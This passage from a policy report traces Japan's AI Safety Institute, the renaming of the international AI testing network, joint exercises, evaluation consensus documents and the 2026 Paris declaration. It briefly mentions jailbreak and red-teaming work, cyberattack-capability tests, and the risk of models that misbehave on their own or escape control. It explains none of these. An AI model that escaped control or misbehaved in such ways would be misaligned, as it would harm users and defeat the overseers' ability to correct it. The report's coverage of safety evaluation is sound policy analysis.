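There is no good public evidence that J-AISI has tested a frontier model (one of the most advanced available) on its own, outside the international network's joint exercises. In its March 2026 report, J-AISI said it would build a testing environment and then work towards testing such models for misuse. In May, Murakami listed J-AISI's evaluation work to date as its comparisons of Japanese and American guidance, its evaluation guide and its software tool, but she did not name a model that it had tested.

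The November outline says that J-AISI carries out safety evaluations of AI models, which complicates this slightly, but it names no models and cites no results. J-AISI may have begun testing after May, perhaps under a confidential agreement with a developer, or the officials may have meant the joint exercises. No such test is documented, but one may have happened, since a confidential test would leave little public trace.

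### What caused the change

The evidence that the foreign renamings caused the institute's move towards security is weak. J-AISI's security work started too early to be a response, and its big expansion came ten months after Britain's change of name. None of the Japanese plans gives either renaming as a reason. The vocabulary may have had some influence, since the AI Basic Plan uses the British institute's new name and Takaichi asked for "AI security" and a staff the size of Britain's in the same sentence. But the plan's goal was to match the British institute's size, and Murakami wanted to match its ability to test models, both of which Britain had started building under the old name.

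Britain's example is the best-documented cause of the December 2025 expansion. Within five days, the ruling party, the prime minister and the AI Basic Plan all used the British institute as their benchmark. Murakami then told audiences in March and May that J-AISI was strengthening itself to evaluate AI "like UK AISI".

New cyber capabilities explain more of what happened in 2026. In December they were already one of the party's two main reasons for strengthening J-AISI, and after Mythos they became prominent in the government's plans. The November outline justified new legal duties partly by growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected behaviour. It also cited laws in California and the EU that already impose duties on developers.

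The prime minister linked the legal review to security on 9 November, when she told a French-hosted conference on AI security that Japan would revise its AI law and related rules. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reports that the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, explained her remarks the next day. He said Japan would use J-AISI's expertise to work more closely with other countries on assessing risks and sharing information.

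## What did the renamings mean for the international network and for Japan's place in it?

J-AISI's main forum for technical work with other countries is the Network, a group of ten government bodies that test AI. In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name too. They still met and published together, but now described their purpose as measuring AI better rather than reducing its risks. Japan accepted the new name but kept using "safety" in its own diplomacy.

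### The mission in 2024

The Network began at the invitation of the United States, as Murakami and colleagues told a Japanese AI conference in May 2025. On 21 November 2024, representatives of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States met in San Francisco and issued the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). The statement describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, explain the risks of advanced AI to governments and the public, and suggest ways to "minimize harm". The phrase "AI safety" appears about fifteen times in roughly 500 words.

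The members set four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- testing, including common best practices and possibly joint exercises
- guidance, such as shared ways of interpreting test results
- inclusion, meaning that countries at every level of development should get information and tools

The members hedged most of these plans with "where appropriate" or "as appropriate". Their statement also doesn't name any particular danger, such as cyberattacks, weapons or bias. A member could therefore change its own priorities without breaking with the Network, as Britain did three months later.

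The members have met at least six times since then, counting the launch. Most of the details below come from AISI Japan's annual report.

| Meeting | Held alongside | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | – | Mission statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Blog post on the second joint testing exercise |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | – | Reports on the second and third exercises |
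| San Diego, December 2025 | NeurIPS, an AI research conference | New name, with Britain as coordinator |
| India, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Document on points of agreement and open questions |
| Seoul, July 2026 | ICML, another research conference | First best-practice guide |

### Testing models together

In a joint testing exercise, several members test the same AI models and compare their methods. The comparison matters because a model's score depends partly on how the testers word their questions and grade the answers.

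The second exercise tested models in different languages. J-AISI posted its first account of it on 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech in Paris. Murakami and colleagues described languages and cybersecurity as the two main themes of one of the Network's technical tracks. Their team came from the IPA, the University of Tokyo, Japan's National Institute of Informatics and the company SherLOCK, so J-AISI was relying on partners for its international work, as it did for its domestic work.

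The third exercise moved on to agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The members looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Japan led the exercise with Britain and Singapore, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

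The members published this work on 17 July 2025, after the British and American institutes had changed their names. Its subjects could be described as either "safety" or "security". Kyle's list of security risks included fraud and cyberattacks, and J-AISI's definition of AI safety covered leaks and attacks.

It isn't clear whether the United States took part in the third exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names nine participants, with the United States the only member missing. But the list begins with "including", and J-AISI's notice of the second and third reports refers to ten countries. CAISI hosted the Network's next meeting, so the United States had not left the Network even if it skipped the exercise.

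### The new name

The members adopted the new name in San Diego in the first week of December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, dates the meeting to the previous week and says it "confirmed" the change. J-AISI's annual report also says that members agreed on the name there. Elsewhere J-AISI has mistakenly dated the change to February 2026, possibly because members met in India that month and issued their first joint document under the new name.

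The British government said the new name reflected the Network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI. Britain also became the Network's coordinator. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress", and the interim director of its institute, Adam Beaumont, promised to help partners develop rigorous and practical tests. These statements explain the addition of "measurement" but not the removal of "safety", which MLex immediately noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

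No member has said publicly who proposed the new name. The United States had the clearest motive, since Lutnick had removed "safety" from its institute's name six months earlier. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part in order to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also says the agreement reached after San Diego reflects much of CAISI's work. This is good evidence that the Americans influenced what the Network produced, but it doesn't show they asked for the name.

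The new name may have helped keep the United States in the group. CAISI would have been an awkward member of a network of "AI Safety Institutes", and NIST readily advertised its role after the change. But no available source says that the Americans threatened to leave or made the name a condition of staying.

There was also a more ordinary reason to change the network's name. By December 2025, only five of the ten members had a body called an AI safety institute. "Measurement, evaluation and science" described work that all ten could say they did.

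Japan said very little about the Network's renaming. J-AISI's annual report records the agreement and moves straight on to Japan's efforts to introduce its evaluation tools to the other members, all under a heading that still uses the Network's old name. J-AISI presumably consented as a member, but there is no sign of whether it welcomed the change, resisted it or didn't mind.

### What the members now agree on

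The Network published its first statement of common ground on 13 February 2026, a few days before the India summit. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement, most of which are about good scientific practice. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
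- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each test separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are, and make tests resemble real use
- consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work better in some than in others

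The last point continues the theme of the second joint exercise and matters a great deal to Japan, whose companies and public use AI mainly in Japanese.

The members left five questions open: what evaluators with limited money and time should test first, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it, and whether tests should use "risk models". A risk model is a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. For a test of hacking ability, it might set out who would use the AI model, against what target, and what the AI model would add to the tools they already had.

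The members founded the Network in 2024 partly to reduce harm, but by 2026 they could not agree on whether a test needs a theory of harm. The disagreement may not mean much, since some people at the meeting were only pointing out that many evaluations, such as those using public benchmarks, don't measure risk. But it fits the change of name, because a network devoted to measurement can include tests unrelated to danger.

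The Network's first best-practice guide followed in July 2026, at the time of the Seoul meeting. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers with software, often using another AI model. It covers choosing a test, designing the procedure, running it and fixing faults, with a particular focus on "capability elicitation", or getting a model to show what it can do. A badly prompted model may fail a task it could have completed, and the evaluator may then wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability.

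The guide acknowledges that evaluators who rely on machine grading may come to favour whatever a machine can easily score, so the members advise checking a sample of the grades against human judgement.

The guide leaves out much of the work that bears most directly on danger:

- red teaming
- tests of agents
- studies of whether AI makes a person better at a task than, say, an internet search would
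- tests of "propensity", meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way

Capability is what a model could do if someone misused it or if it escaped control, while propensity is whether it would misbehave on its own. The members also excluded the interpretation of results, which had been their only example of guidance in 2024. They say they may cover these areas later, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as the next focus.

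The mission statement never named a specific risk, so none has dropped out since 2024. If anything, the newer papers are more specific, since the guide gives cyber misuse as a possible reason for testing a model. But the stated purpose has changed. The members now say they want to build trust and "support confident adoption" of AI, and the February document uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name. This can't have troubled Japan much, as Murakami had been arguing since 2025 that the point of safety was to get companies to use AI.

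Japan has been less visible in the Network's writing than in its testing. The guide builds on a NIST draft, and J-AISI wrote none of the posts in a series on the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, France about priorities and Canada about what to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), names the EU's AI Office as the fourth contributor. J-AISI's industry working group had experience relevant to Singapore's subject. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes that the institutes' directors had discussed this question at length in San Diego.

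J-AISI's ambitions are larger than this record. In its annual report, it said it wanted to "lead the international response to the evaluation of AI of concern". With so few staff, it may have had to choose between writing for the Network and its work in Japan.

### Japan's own diplomacy

Outside the Network, Japan has used "safety", "security" and "trustworthy" side by side. In January 2026 J-AISI and the Cabinet Office held the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI, whose name recalls the Hiroshima AI Process of 2023. Participants discussed how to make AI safer, more secure and more reliable, and heard about the work of other countries' "AI safety and security agencies", a phrase that covers both the institutes that had kept their names and the British one. J-AISI also presented its working group with industry there.

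The government used "trustworthy AI" again in its message to the India summit on 19 February 2026 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2026). Japan promised to help countries in Asia and Africa develop AI that reflects their own languages and cultures, and said it intended to host an AI summit as soon as possible. Two months later, Japan and France issued a joint statement with three pillars. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Economic Diplomacy* lists them as AI safety, AI for security and AI for good, so neither safety nor security replaces the other.

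J-AISI was also building ties with individual institutes. On 8 and 9 October 2026 it held its first technical workshop with South Korea's AI safety institute, for 30 researchers and engineers. According to J-AISI, the Korean side presented its policy research and model testing, and the Japanese side presented its trials in healthcare, robotics, data and conformity assessment. On the second day they discussed how to test models across languages and cultures. Both institutes need to know whether a model that behaves well in English also does so in their own language.

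They spent part of that day on security. The Koreans presented their work on multimodal red teaming, in which testers attack a model that handles images or sound as well as text. Japan could learn from this, because the detailed example in its red teaming guide involves a text-based system. The Japanese side described its benchmark project, now called JAI-Trust. Four of the project's eight groups work on bias, harmful conversations, false information and risks in particular fields, and the other four work on jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), information leaks, agents and security. The workshop is only a start so far, because the institutes announced no joint project or date for another meeting.

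By late October J-AISI had also run its own security test of advanced models, outside the joint exercises. It measured how well the models could develop code for cyberattacks and judged the ability of open-weight models to be "limited". On a 16-point scale, the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. J-AISI had also signed a cooperation memorandum with OpenAI in May, seven months after the one with Anthropic.

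### Did Japan sign the Paris declaration?

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety and security, which Prime Minister Takaichi joined online. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that she called cyberattacks and loss of control new security challenges that countries had to face together. Kyle had also counted loss of control as a security problem in 2025. Takaichi also repeated Japan's wish to host a summit.

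Accounts differ on whether Japan signed the meeting's declaration. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Takaichi did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six signatory countries, not including Japan. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the same six but notes that the list was still open and being updated. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists those six plus Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone.

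Japan probably did sign, slightly later than the first group. The Dutch text appears to be later than the Canadian one, because it refers to "verification", as does the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Canadian text does not. Ziegler may have relied on the earlier list. However, the Dutch list may contain mistakes, since it leaves out Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that appears on the Canadian list. No known statement from the Japanese government settles the matter.

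The declaration's signatories promised to work towards a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. They singled out dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of AI that is misaligned or escapes control. They also gave the Network a role in making test methods and results easier to compare. The declaration therefore relied on the Network while naming dangers that the Network's own mission statement left out. It set no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States does not appear on any of the lists of signatories.
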